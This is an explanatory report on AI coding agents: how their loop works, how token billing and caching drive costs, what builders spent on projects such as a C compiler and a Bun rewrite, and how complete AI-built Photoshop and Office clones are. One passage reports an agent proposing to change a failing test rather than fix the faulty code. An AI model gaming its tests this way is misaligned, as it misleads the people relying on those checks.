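# AI coding tools and the cost of building desktop applications

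## What does building a desktop application involve, and what do AI tools take over?

A desktop application, such as Word, Excel or Photoshop, is a program that a person installs on a Windows, macOS or Linux computer and that works mostly on files stored on that machine. A web application such as Gmail does most of its work on a company's servers, and the user reaches it through a browser.

Large desktop programs have traditionally taken teams of paid developers years to write. Since 2025, individuals and small teams have used AI coding agents to build such programs, including copies of Photoshop, Word and Excel. A coding agent is an AI model running in a loop that reads files, writes code, runs it and reacts to the results with little human input. Builders have reported AI bills ranging from tens to tens of thousands of dollars. Controlled studies of professional developers found much smaller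 gains, and in one well-known study the developers were slower with AI. These results seem to conflict partly because the builders and researchers measured different things.

### The work

Take a simple photo editor. Making one involves roughly eight kinds of work, which overlap and repeat:

1. Deciding what the program should do and for whom. Does it need layers? Does it open raw camera files?
2. Design, both of the windows and menus and of the code's internal structure.
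3. Writing the code.
4. Testing that each feature works, and that new features have not broken old ones.
5. File-format compatibility. An editor that opens Photoshop files has to show them as Photoshop does and save them without losing anything.
6. Performance. The program has to stay quick on a huge picture as well as on the small one the developer tried.
7. Packaging, which means producing an installer that each operating system will let strangers run.
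8. Support: answering users, fixing bugs, keeping up with new versions of Windows and macOS.

Someone who copies an existing program can skip many of the decisions and some of the design work, because the original already determines what the menus contain.

Packaging is probably the step outsiders least expect. Since macOS 10.15, Apple has required developers who distribute outside its App Store to sign the program with an Apple-issued certificate and have Apple notarise it. Without both, a Mac on default settings will not run it. Windows displays strong warnings when a user opens an unsigned program, and some companies block such programs entirely. Microsoft's *Code signing options for Windows app developers* explains that the company signs programs for free if developers submit them to its store in its own package format.

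*The pain of publishing free desktop apps in 2026* (2026) describes a hobby developer's difficulties in publishing a very basic app, built with AI, for macOS and Windows. Apple charges $99 a year for membership, and the developer had waited over two weeks for it to resolve a notarisation error. Windows certificates for use outside the store cost from the low hundreds of dollars to $500 or more a year. With the cheaper kind, Windows continues to show warnings until enough people have installed the program.

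### From completion to teams of agents

AI tools entered this work at the code-writing stage. On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021), a company that hosts software projects, opened a preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or entire functions while a programmer typed. The programmer read each suggestion and took it or left it. (The model behind Copilot was Codex, a name that OpenAI now uses for its coding agents.)

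Chat tools came next. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, according to Wikipedia's *ChatGPT*, and programmers could ask for code in ordinary language, or paste in an error message and ask for the cause. OpenAI (2022) warned that some answers would sound plausible but be wrong. At launch, ChatGPT could not see a project's files or run anything, so programmers had to copy code and error messages back and forth.

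Coding agents work directly in a project's files, so developers no longer have to copy code back and forth. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released one such agent, Claude Code, on 24 February 2025 (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). It could search a project, edit its files, write and run tests and use other command-line programs. A few months later, Willison's *I Shipped a macOS App Built Entirely by Claude Code* (2025) reported that Indragie Karunaratne, who had written Mac software since 2008, had finished a native Mac app of 20,000 lines and estimated that he wrote fewer than 1,000 of them by hand.

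In 2026 builders began running agents in teams. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. A script started a new session whenever one ended, and each agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder, so that no two did the same job. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, but it broke down on the Linux kernel, which was effectively one giant task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. To get around this, Carlini compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random remainder with the new one, so that each agent had a different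 bug to find.

By November 2026, teams of AI agents had grown. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes a tool at the hedge fund Situational Awareness that runs from two to more than a hundred Claude agents at once, while the user sends short messages to a manager agent. The fund owns a large stake in Anthropic, which makes Claude. OpenAI's Brian Yang told a conference that ChatGPT's advertising product contained no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). He also listed sloppy code and unsafe agent actions among the problems.

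People who cannot program can also use agents, through a simpler interface. In Platformer's *The case for making your own apps*, the journalist Casey Newton, who says he cannot write a line of code, describes using a product called Glaze to make a searchable archive of his columns. Glaze turns a plain-English description into a Mac app that works offline, and it runs partly on Claude Code and Codex.

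### One pass through the loop

All of these share a fairly simple mechanism, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains. An ordinary program sends the model a text containing the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, such as one for running commands. If the model replies with a tool request, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back. The cycle stops when the model replies with a closing message instead. The text grows with every step, which adds to the bill because AI companies charge by the token (a word or part of a word).

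Suppose the owner of the photo editor types: add an Undo command that reverses the last fifty actions. A session might go like this, following the pattern for fixing failing tests in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*:

1. The model requests a search for every place where the code changes the picture. The search turns up the brush, the fill tool, the text tool and the crop tool.
2. The model requests the contents of those files.
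3. The model writes a history list, has each tool save the picture before changing it, and adds a menu item and a keyboard shortcut.
4. The model writes a test (draw a line, undo, compare with the original) and a similar test for each other tool, then has the program build the editor and run them.
5. The crop test fails, because Undo restores the colours but not the picture's size. The error message goes into the text, the model edits the code, and the tests pass.
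6. The model replies that Undo is ready, and the loop ends.

Nobody typed any code, but the owner now finds that removing one brush stroke takes forty presses of Undo, because the code saves a step for every few pixels of movement. Worse, the program keeps a full copy of the picture for each step. With a 24-megapixel photograph at four bytes a pixel, fifty copies fill 4.8 gigabytes of memory. The tests missed this because they used a tiny image. An agent could fix both faults in minutes once someone pointed them out.

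In this session the agent did the coding, most of the testing and some of the internal design. It could also have handled performance if the request had set a memory limit, and file compatibility if the owner had supplied real Photoshop files for comparison. How much of the work an agent takes over depends heavily on what it can check its results against.

A failed check can also lead an agent to make the wrong change. In *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, O'Mahony (2025) found that the agent he built sometimes proposed changing a failing test instead of the faulty code, so he had to add an instruction against it. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the feedback his agents received, because a flawed test leads agents to solve the wrong problem.

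People can hand over more than writing the code. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the simplest arrangement is the one described above, where a person checks each result and writes the next request. In a longer-running version, the person sets a measurable goal and a maximum number of attempts, and a second model sends the agent back to work until it meets the goal or reaches the limit. In another example, which includes support work, an agent looks for new bug reports every hour, fixes what it finds, has other agents review the fixes, and then replies.

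Packaging is less clearly divided between the AI tool and the developer. In OpenAI's *Build for macOS*, a guide for Codex users, the agent writes the build script and prepares the signing and notarisation steps. The guide warns that an app that launches on the developer's own Mac may still not be ready for signing or notarisation. The developer remains responsible for the certificate, the account and the fee.

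People still decide what to build and judge whether the result is any good. Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, reviewed Carlini's compiler. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarises Lattner's view that AI automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

### How researchers measure the effect

Karunaratne can count his lines of code, but nobody knows how long the same app would have taken him that summer without Claude Code. Builders' own accounts lack this comparison, but researchers have a few standard ways to make it.

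In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get the AI. Suppose a firm flips a coin for each of 200 bug reports to decide whether to use AI, and the fixes take 80 minutes on average with AI and 100 without. Random assignment spreads the hard bugs roughly evenly between the two groups, so the 20-minute gap reflects the effect of the AI, apart from chance variation.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an estimate is because of chance. The method used to calculate a 95% interval would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the saving in the bug trial is 20%, with an interval from 5% to 35%, the AI very likely helped, though by an uncertain amount. If the interval runs from −10% to 50%, the same 20% is also compatible with the AI having slowed people down.

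Companies seldom assign tools at random, so researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted a tool with the change in a similar group that did not. Suppose a team that adopts an agent goes from 10 to 15 pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) a week, while a team without it goes from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is (15 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 3 pull requests a week. This assumes that both teams would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which is doubtful if the most eager and fastest-improving team adopted first.

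### Three meanings of productivity

Even a well-run study supports conclusions only about what it measured, and people use "productivity" for at least three different quantities. Most of the disagreement about AI coding comes from confusing them.

Time per task is how long one defined job takes. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reports that in early tests Claude Code completed in one pass tasks that would normally take 45 minutes or more by hand. Output per week is how much a person or team gets done, often counted in pull requests. Corwin (2026), in *From one Claude Code session to a team of agents*, describes going from an hour a night on a single feature of his game to about eight pull requests a day. Cost per finished product is the total spent to make something people can use.

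Time per task and weekly output can change by very different amounts. Suppose a tool halves the time for tasks that fill ten hours of a developer's forty-hour week. The developer gains only five hours, enough to raise weekly output by about a seventh. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. An agent might need three hours for a job that a good developer does in two, and a study of that job would report a slowdown. A developer who runs ten such agents at once still gets far more done in a week, provided the jobs are separate and someone has time to review the results. Kalzumeus Software argues for teams of agents on this basis, noting that a developer may be faster than any one agent but can run as many as he likes.

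The cost of a finished product depends on which expenses are counted and what counts as finished. Carlini's compiler cost just under $20,000 in AI charges, which he says is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write it himself, but that figure excludes his own working time. He also does not consider the compiler a drop-in replacement for an established one. It relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and even with every optimisation on, it generates less efficient code than GCC does with every optimisation off.

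## What do builders report spending on tokens, and how does the bill add up?

Carlini's compiler, which cost just under $20,000, is towards the expensive end of what builders report. Their figures range from $20 for a photo editor to about $165,000 for translating a programming tool of more than half a million lines into another language. The jobs differ in size, but two people who build much the same thing can also report very different sums, because of how AI companies charge for agents and what each person counts.

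### Why re-reading costs more than writing

Each time the agent calls the model, it resends the accumulated text of the session, and the AI company charges for all of it as input, including files the agent opened much earlier and the model's previous replies.

The input therefore grows much faster than the work. Suppose a session starts with S tokens of text and each step adds g more. The first step sends S tokens, the second S + g, the third S + 2g, and so on. Over n steps,

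total input = nS + g × n(n − 1) / 2

The second part grows with the square of n, and in a long session it makes up nearly all of the total.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 people, including the researchers, used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. Each step added an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens. If a session starts with 20,000 tokens and each step adds 1,750, an agent that works for 100 steps sends 10.7 million tokens in total. An agent that works for 200 steps sends 38.8 million, which is 3.6 times as many. Only about 350,000 of those tokens are new text, and the rest is earlier text sent to the model again.

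Ordinary chat also resends its history, but over far fewer turns. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 real bug reports and found that an agent fixing a bug used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat with a model about code.

A model can take in only so much text at once. Near that limit, the agent program replaces the history with a short summary and starts accumulating again, which developers call compaction. From then on, the total grows roughly in line with the number of steps. Fewer than one in ten of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged reached that point. The newer Claude models accept a million tokens, and filling that at 1,750 tokens a step takes about 560 steps.

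At full price these totals would make agents unaffordable for most hobbyists. To avoid that, AI companies store text that the model has already processed and charge much less to read it again. This is cached input. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed these rates for Claude Opus 4.6, per million tokens:

- $5 for ordinary input
- $6.25 to process new text and store it in the cache for five minutes
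- $0.50 to read text back from the cache
- $25 for output, the text that the model writes

*Context Has a Price* (2026) puts the bill into a short formula:

cost = U + cC + pO

Here U, C and O are the uncached input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to an uncached one. For Opus 4.6, c is 0.1 and p is 5. Multiplying the result by $5 per million gives dollars. (The formula leaves out the small surcharge for storing text.)

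If the model writes 500 of the 1,750 tokens that each step adds, a 100-step session costs about $7.70 and a 200-step session about $24. Cache reads account for 68% of the shorter session's bill and 80% of the longer one's. Two separate 100-step sessions would cost about $15.40, so splitting a job into fresh sessions saves money, provided the model doesn't use the first fifty steps of the second session to rediscover what it found in the first.

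Measured bills follow the same pattern. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, re-reading cached text made up 59.5% of the cost at list prices, newly added text 29.2% and output 11.2%. The median step read 119,000 tokens from the cache and wrote 214. A smaller analysis of agent logs, *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), found 260 cached tokens for every token the model generated. In sessions of at least 20 turns, the average cached reading per turn rose from 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of the session to 372,000 in the last. The agent re-read the whole history even on turns when the developer only asked a question and the agent ran no tools.

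So a long file can cost far more over a session than it does when the agent first opens it. Anthropic estimates that a 100-kilobyte page of documentation comes to about 25,000 tokens. If an agent fetches one early in a session, storing it costs about 16 cents, and each later step adds 1.25 cents, or another $2.50 after 200 steps. Carlini had his test program print a few lines at most and send everything else to a log file that the agents could search. He did this to keep useless text from distracting the model, but it also lowers the bill.

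### One bill, worked through

In 2026 a single agent built a clone of Google Docs, the browser-based word processor, in about eight hours. The reported bill was $170 for 233 million input tokens and 1.5 million output tokens. Most of that sum can be calculated from the Opus 4.6 prices, which Anthropic also charged for Opus 4.5, 4.7 and 4.8.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
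| Cached input | 233 million | $0.50 | $116.50 |
| Output | 1.5 million | $25 | $37.50 |
| Total | | | $154.00 |
| Total if no input came from the cache | 233 million in, 1.5 million out | $5 and $25 | $1,202.50 |

The missing $16 is probably the cost of storing text in the cache. If 2.8 million of the input tokens were billed at the storage price of $6.25 per million instead of $0.50, the total comes to $170. That would mean the agent read almost 99% of its input from the cache. Without the caching discount, the same eight hours would have cost about seven times as much.

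In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged, an average step took about 28 seconds, with 11.5 spent on the model's writing and 17 on running tools. At that pace, eight hours is about a thousand steps, so the 233 million tokens come to about 230,000 a step. By Anthropic's rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of a word, the agent was sending the model some 170,000 words, the length of a long novel, about every half minute. All the code and commentary that the model wrote in those eight hours cost less than a third as much as the re-reading.

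The bill also works out to about $21 for each hour that one coding agent works. The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the newer Opus 5.5 at $4 for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input. Those prices would reduce the $154 in the table to about $77.

### Two ways to lose the discount

The clone's $170 bill depended on almost all of its input coming from the cache. Across all of Zhu and colleagues' sessions, 95.7% of input came from the cache. At that rate, three percentage points lower than the clone's, the clone would have cost about $210, because a token that misses the cache costs more than twelve times as much as one that hits it.

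Most misses happen because a person has stepped away. On Anthropic's cheaper setting, the stored text expires after five minutes. If a developer leaves a 200,000-token session open over lunch and then asks one more question, the next step has to process and store the whole history again, for $1.25 instead of the 10 cents it would have cost to read it from the cache. A cache that lasts an hour is available at $10 per million tokens stored. In the logged sessions, steps drew 97.5% of their input from the cache when they followed a tool result and 84.4% when they followed a message from a person. Misses made the AI companies reprocess 3.8 times as many tokens as the developers and their tools had added. An agent that works alone through the night, as the clone's may have done, avoids the misses caused by a person stepping away.

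Deleting text to save tokens can also break the cache. The cache works only for an unbroken stretch from the beginning of the text, so everything after a deletion counts as new. Suppose that in the same 200,000-token session, the program removes an old 30,000-token log that comes after the first 20,000 tokens. The next step can still read those 20,000 tokens cheaply, but it has to store the other 150,000 again, so it costs about 95 cents instead of 10. Each later step saves 1.5 cents, so the deletion takes 57 steps to pay for itself. If the agent finishes in 40, the deletion has made the job more expensive.

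*Context Has a Price* points out that a method can reduce token use and still raise the cost, and that few papers on cutting token use report the prices needed to tell whether it did. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) adds that a limit on how long the text may grow caps the size of each request, but the bill is the sum of all requests and keeps rising for as long as the agent runs.

### What builders report

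First-hand figures for desktop applications are scarce. The cheapest build with a reported cost is RasterLab, an editor for raw camera files. Its developer wanted to know how good an image editor $20 spent on a Claude subscription would buy, and *RasterLab* describes the result after one month. Claude Code wrote nearly all the code, while the developer chose the direction and reviewed the output. The editor leaves the original photographs unchanged and offers 35 operations, including noise reduction and panorama stitching. It also has a photo library with ratings and search.

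Speed was the recurring problem. Claude had predicted that its design would make the sliders respond smoothly, but each adjustment took 800 milliseconds until Claude added a low-resolution preview that appears while the slider is moving. The first version of noise reduction removed almost no noise at its default settings because the code treated noise as fine detail and blended it back in. The developer considers the program usable but warns that it is alpha software, an early version for testing. They give no token count but say they did not use the full $20 allowance.

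Photon Studio, an image editor modelled on Photoshop, cost a hundred times as much. Walker (2026) reports in *This vibecoded image editor cost $2,000 to build* that a former Photoshop user made it with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by vibe coding, which means describing a program to an AI and accepting its code with little or no reading. The first version took $2,000 worth of tokens, and the total has reportedly risen since the program came out around August 2026. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, opens Photoshop files with their layers intact and is free, with an optional one-time fee for extras. The developer claims it supports 99% of Photoshop's features. Walker's $2,000 figure is second-hand, and "worth of tokens" could mean that the developer paid that sum or used a subscription.

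A third editor has no reported cost. PerkyZZ (2026), in *Phototux [pre-release]*, introduced this Linux image editor on a user forum in September 2026. It has 28 ways of blending layers and can import and export layered Photoshop files. The project credits its maker and "Claude/Cursor" as joint authors (Cursor is a code editor with built-in agents). PerkyZZ says that he made all the design decisions and reviewed every line. Another forum member looked through the project's history, found an AI named as co-author on almost every change after 15 July, and asked what "reviewed" meant in practice and how much he had corrected by hand. PerkyZZ replied that he had no time for the question. The human contribution is hard to establish even when the builder is open about using AI, as in this case.

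The builds with both a bill and a token count are useful for comparison, but none of them is a desktop application.

The smallest is pixo, a library programmers can use to compress images in their own software. *Building low-level software with only coding agents* describes how its builder made it in five days over a holiday break with Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. He used 520 agent conversations and 350 million tokens, most of them cached, for a total of $287. The average conversation cost 55 cents, close to the median of 61 cents per session in *TraceLab*. He wrote no code by hand but reviewed most of the roughly 38,000 lines, more than half of which are tests. He started one task from his phone and merged the finished code a few hours later. The library is nearly as fast as a well-established one written in C, though he does not expect people to switch to it.

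Carlini reports using 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens on the C compiler, but these don't obviously account for his bill of almost $20,000. At $25 per million, the output cost $3,500. Charging all the input at the full $5 per million, with no caching, adds $10,000, for a total of $13,500. The most likely explanation is that the 2 billion excludes text read from the cache. Another 13 billion cached tokens would fill the gap, although some sessions may also have run at a higher rate. Cached text is easy to leave out, because the "input tokens" field in the records that Anthropic and others return to customers can exclude it. In the logs examined in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, that field and the output together made up just 0.38% of all tokens.

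The largest bill is for Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes translating it from the programming language Zig into Rust to eliminate a class of memory errors that Rust's compiler catches. He used mainly an early version of Claude Fable 5, with about 64 agents running at once for 11 days in May 2026. One agent wrote each piece of code and two others checked it for faults. The work used 5.9 billion uncached input tokens, 72 billion cached input tokens and 690 million output tokens.

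At Fable 5's list prices of $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens, the uncached input costs $59,000, the cached input $72,000 and the output $34,500. This time the total, $165,500, is close to Sumner's estimate of around $165,000. Caching mattered as much as in the small builds. Without it, the same tokens would have cost about $814,000. Before Sumner merged it, the new version passed Bun's full test suite on all six types of machine the project supports. It also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

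| Build | Date | Model | Tokens | Reported cost | Calendar time | Human role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RasterLab*, desktop photo editor | Not given | Claude | Not given | $20 subscription | One month | Set direction, reviewed output | Usable, alpha quality |
| Photon Studio, desktop image editor, from Walker | About August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not given | $2,000 at first, more since | Not given | Former Photoshop user directing the AI | Free on three operating systems |
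| PhotoTux, desktop image editor, from PerkyZZ | September 2026 | Claude, through Cursor and other tools | Not given | Not given | Not given | Says he made all decisions and reviewed every line | Pre-release version 0.1.0 |
| Comparator: Google Docs clone, web application | 2026 | At Claude Opus prices | 233 million in, 1.5 million out | $170 | About 8 hours | One agent did the building | Browser-based word processor |
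| Comparator: pixo, image library | Holiday break, late 2025 | Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 350 million, mostly cached | $287 | Five days | Planned, reviewed most code | Works, with 900 tests |
| Comparator: C compiler, from Carlini | Early 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 2 billion in, 140 million out | Just under $20,000 | Two weeks | Designed the tests and the agents' set-up | Builds Linux, not a drop-in replacement |
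| Comparator: Bun rewrite, from Sumner | May 2026 | Fable 5, early version | 78 billion in, 690 million out | About $165,000 | 11 days | Planned, monitored, fixed the process | In daily use |

The average price was surprisingly similar among the builds that counted all their tokens. The Google Docs clone cost 72 cents per million tokens of every kind, pixo 82 cents, and the sessions in *TraceLab* 73 cents. For an Opus-class model in the first half of 2026, multiplying the full token count by 75 cents per million would have given a fairly close estimate of the bill. Bun's average was higher, at $2.10, because Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus and the agents read a smaller share of their input, about 92%, from the cache.

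### Why the figures do not line up

The dollar figures mix at least two measures, API prices and subscription fees. The API price is the published rate per token, which a customer pays when a program sends requests directly to the AI company. Most individuals instead pay a flat monthly fee for a subscription with usage limits, and the API price of the tokens they get for it varies widely. Xihe 曦和, in *I Finally Checked What My AI Coding Tools Actually Cost*, ran a free tool that multiplies a user's logged tokens by the API price, and found that a month on a $200 plan would have cost $1,428, or seven times the fee. Another subscriber to a $200 plan used tokens worth 155 times the fee, according to *I used $30,983 of AI tokens last month in Claude code*. That builder runs a public leaderboard for token use and so had an incentive to run up a large total.

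Applying those two ratios to RasterLab's $20 gives an API price between $140 and $3,100. The top of that range is implausible, since the developer had a smaller plan and left some of it unused, but the range shows that the $20 is a poor measure of the amount of AI work. It is still a usable budget figure for someone repeating the project on the same plan, but not for a company paying by the token.

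The $165,000 for the Bun rewrite, at the other end of the table, is the API price of the tokens the agents used. Nobody paid it, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, Sumner works there, and Anthropic's staff do not have to pay for their tokens (Willison, 2026). Carlini works at Anthropic too. These sums are a fair guide to what an outsider would have owed, but an outsider might well have stopped at a tenth of the amount, or used one agent instead of two to check the code.

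Even at API prices, the cost of the same job can depend on how the builder buys the tokens. Anthropic charged six times its normal rate for a faster version of Opus 4.6, and half the normal rate for requests that could wait. Cursor adds a markup to the AI companies' rates when agents run on its servers, according to *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*. Glaze, the product for making Mac apps, sells a monthly plan rather than tokens or hours. Platformer's *Vibe coding has escaped the terminal* reports that new users got enough free credits for an app or two and then needed a plan at $20 a month.

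The amount of text in a token also varies between models. Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens starting with Opus 4.7, and the same text may now use up to 35% more tokens. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had the same prices per token, but reading the same file could cost a third more with 4.7.

Dividing the bill by lines of code does not help either. Pixo cost less than a cent per line, Bun about 16 cents and the compiler about 20. Bun's figure is partly due to the price of Fable 5 and the two reviewing agents. Carlini's agents spent much of their time chasing faults in the hardest parts of the Linux kernel. A session that changes three lines can use as many tokens as one that writes a thousand.

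None of the bills includes the builder's time, and no builder reports the total hours, though they were clearly substantial. Sumner spent about three hours discussing the translation with Claude before it began, then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. At one point agents working in the same folder were undoing each other's changes, and later the tests crashed the machine several times. Pixo's builder decided which file formats to support and how much speed to trade for a smaller program, and he threw out a first web page that worked but looked sloppy.

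Calendar time can't replace a count of the hours of attention. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues logged, 92.3% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for the person, largely because people left sessions open for hours or days. RasterLab's month could include 15 hours of attention or 150.

The reported totals leave out some of the work. The $20,000 covers only Carlini's successful attempt with Opus 4.6, but he had given the same compiler task to every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models barely produced a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not handle any big real-world project. Near the end of the Opus 4.6 attempt, he tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, without much success, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked. Sumner's count stops when he merged the code, so it excludes the 11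 rounds of automated security review that followed.

The study by Bai and colleagues gives some idea of how much the discarded runs might matter. Each model attempted each bug four times. On average, the attempt that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates rose slightly from the lowest-token attempt to the next and then levelled off. In the high-token attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. The models used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them could fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed. The difference was under half a million tokens per bug for GPT-5 and about 2 million for the Chinese model Kimi K2. The models date from 2025 or early 2026, and current ones may be better at recognising when to give up. The bugs were also far smaller jobs than a whole program.

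Builders cannot easily predict such a run. When Bai and colleagues asked the models to estimate their own token use before starting, the estimates correlated only weakly with the real figures (0.39 at best, where 1 would be perfect), and every model underestimated. The practical protection is a spending limit, which caps the cost of a failed run.

These accounts also mostly describe attempts that worked, since hardly anyone writes up a program that never ran. Several of the writers also had something to promote: Photon Studio sells extras, and the compiler and the Bun rewrite demonstrate Anthropic's own models. For example, three people might each spend $250 trying to build a word processor and give up, while a fourth succeeds for $170 and writes a post about it. The post would be accurate, but the four together would have spent $920 on one word processor.

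## How complete are the AI-built copies of Photoshop and Microsoft Office?

The developer of Photon Studio, the $2,000 image editor, claims that it supports 99% of Photoshop's features. A photographer can't tell from that percentage whether the program would do her work. The estimates for ArtCraft, a larger family of copies, are more useful because its developers estimate separately how many features they have copied and how far people can rely on the result. In October 2026 ArtCraft's versions of Word and Excel had almost 90% of the originals' commands, but its versions of Photoshop, Excel and PowerPoint were each only about half ready for real work.

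### From an empty category to a dozen copies

In May 2026 a programmer writing as gizmo64k published an essay called "Where are the vibecoded Photoshops?" Gizmo64k argued that if AI really did the hard part of programming, people would have used it to build rivals to Photoshop and Excel, and nobody had. On 9 October a developer writing as Shokunin Studio answered with a report that counted about a dozen AI-built copies of Photoshop and other Adobe programs, plus dozens of variants. The Shokunin Studio figures below are second-hand, because they come from *A Dozen Vibe-Coded Photoshops, and Zero Decent Brushstrokes* (Hermes, 2026), an AI-written summary of both pieces.

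ArtCraft got most of the attention. On 3 October Brandon Thomas, a software engineer, posted on X that he had vibe coded replacements for seven Adobe programs in Rust. *ArtCraft review* (Popular AI, 2026) lists them as PhotoCraft for Photoshop, LightCraft for Lightroom, VectorCraft for Illustrator, FilmCraft for Premiere Pro, EffectCraft for After Effects, DesignCraft for InDesign and PdfCraft for Acrobat Pro. Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5. *ArtCraft* (PHLEARN, 2026), published on a site that teaches Photoshop, reports that the Photoshop copy took two weeks.

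According to TechSpot's *Software is over* (2026), Thomas says he has 15 years in the industry, about ten of them with Rust. He says Adobe's cancellation fees helped motivate him. The US government sued Adobe over those fees in 2024, and the company agreed to a $150 million settlement in March 2026 while denying wrongdoing. The programs are free and open source. Thomas says ArtCraft's sales of tokens for AI image and video models will help pay for the programs' development.

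In his launch announcement on Reddit, Thomas predicted 100% parity with Adobe within a month. He then said on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, that reaching 99% would take months rather than years. He also wrote there that the project was "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026).

The Office copies followed about ten days after the first seven programs. TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* (2026) describes WordCraft, GridCraft and DeckCraft, which imitate Word, Excel and PowerPoint. WordCraft looks almost identical to Word. It opens and saves Word files, tracks changes, checks spelling offline and can fill in form letters from Outlook contacts.

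By 13 October, Popular AI had counted twelve ArtCraft programs. ArtCraft's home page, *Capable open source tools*, later listed seventeen, including tools for audio, animation and 3D textures. It still labelled PhotoCraft "early alpha".

### What the percentages count

Feature parity is the share of the original program's commands or functions that a copy offers in some form. Readiness is how far someone can rely on the copy for real work. A copy of Word with a Track Changes button that marks insertions and deletions gets full parity credit for that feature. Its readiness depends on whether a lawyer can send a contract to a client who uses Word, get it back with forty edits, accept half of them and still have the right clause numbers.

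These are the project's own scores from October 2026:

| Copy | Original | Features in place | Ready for real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | No single figure | About 45% |
| WordCraft | Word | 88% of ribbon commands, about 60% feature parity overall | Not given |
| GridCraft | Excel | 89% of ribbon and menu commands, about 98% of worksheet functions | About 50% |
| DeckCraft | PowerPoint | 79% of 191 features | About 55% |

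(The ribbon is the strip of buttons across the top of an Office program.)

WordCraft has two feature scores that differ by 28 points. The lower one presumably also covers behavior that has no button, such as how Word breaks a long table across pages. A copy's headline score therefore depends heavily on what its developer chose to count, and Photon Studio's 99% comes with no explanation of what was counted.

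Loupia (2026, *Après Photoshop, ce développeur recrée Word, Excel et PowerPoint gratuitement avec l’IA*) read the road maps for the copies of Word, Excel and PowerPoint and concluded that none could replace its original for daily use.

PhotoCraft's developers at first emphasised how many Photoshop features they had implemented. After people began using the program, the developers started estimating its readiness separately and arrived at a much lower figure, 45%. This is their own judgement, not the result of an outside test. Popular AI tried the programs and broadly agreed with the ranking based on the developers' scores.

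Readiness falls so far below parity partly because a job uses many commands. Suppose each command in a photo editor behaves correctly 95% of the time, and a retouching job needs 14 of them. If the faults are independent, the chance of finishing the job without a fault is 0.95^14, or about 49%. The developers could raise that to 90% without adding any features, but they would have to make each command work about 99.25% of the time, which means removing roughly six out of every seven faults.

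### What testers found

Reviewers who installed the programs in their first ten days found that a good deal worked. Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) reports that Ernie Smith was editing a picture within a couple of minutes, in a program that had detected his graphics card automatically. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* puts the downloads at up to about 50 megabytes, compared with several gigabytes for each Adobe program.

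Popular AI found working layers, masks, filters, vector tools and video timelines. It judged PhotoCraft useful for basic and moderate editing, and considered VectorCraft one of the strongest programs in the set, particularly for people who don't need to exchange Adobe files. AppleInsider's *There's a vibe-coded Adobe Creative Suite clone, and it's pretty good* (2026) was also favourable, with some reservations.

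The failures were mostly in details that a screenshot doesn't reveal:

- Photoshop's PSD files. Popular AI called dependable exchange of these files PhotoCraft's biggest professional weakness, especially when they contain complex structures specific to Adobe.
- Raw photographs. Downes (2026), in *Software is over*, could not import the raw files from his camera into LightCraft, which is a serious gap in a program for developing raw files. He had to edit the JPG versions instead.
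- Colour and fonts. Smith found the colour pickers and secondary menus rough. He could enter a colour by its code in PhotoCraft but not in DesignCraft, and DesignCraft did not detect his fonts until he installed an update.
- Professional workflows. In EffectCraft and DesignCraft, Popular AI found many familiar commands, but core tasks still broke down in real use.
- Brushes. According to Shokunin Studio, none of the dozen copies it followed has a brush engine (the code that turns the movement of a pen or mouse into paint) to match Photoshop's.
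- Very large pictures. Shokunin Studio reports that performance collapses on canvases larger than about 8,000 pixels a side. In the most prominent copy, pasting and undoing briefly freeze the program on a billboard-sized picture.

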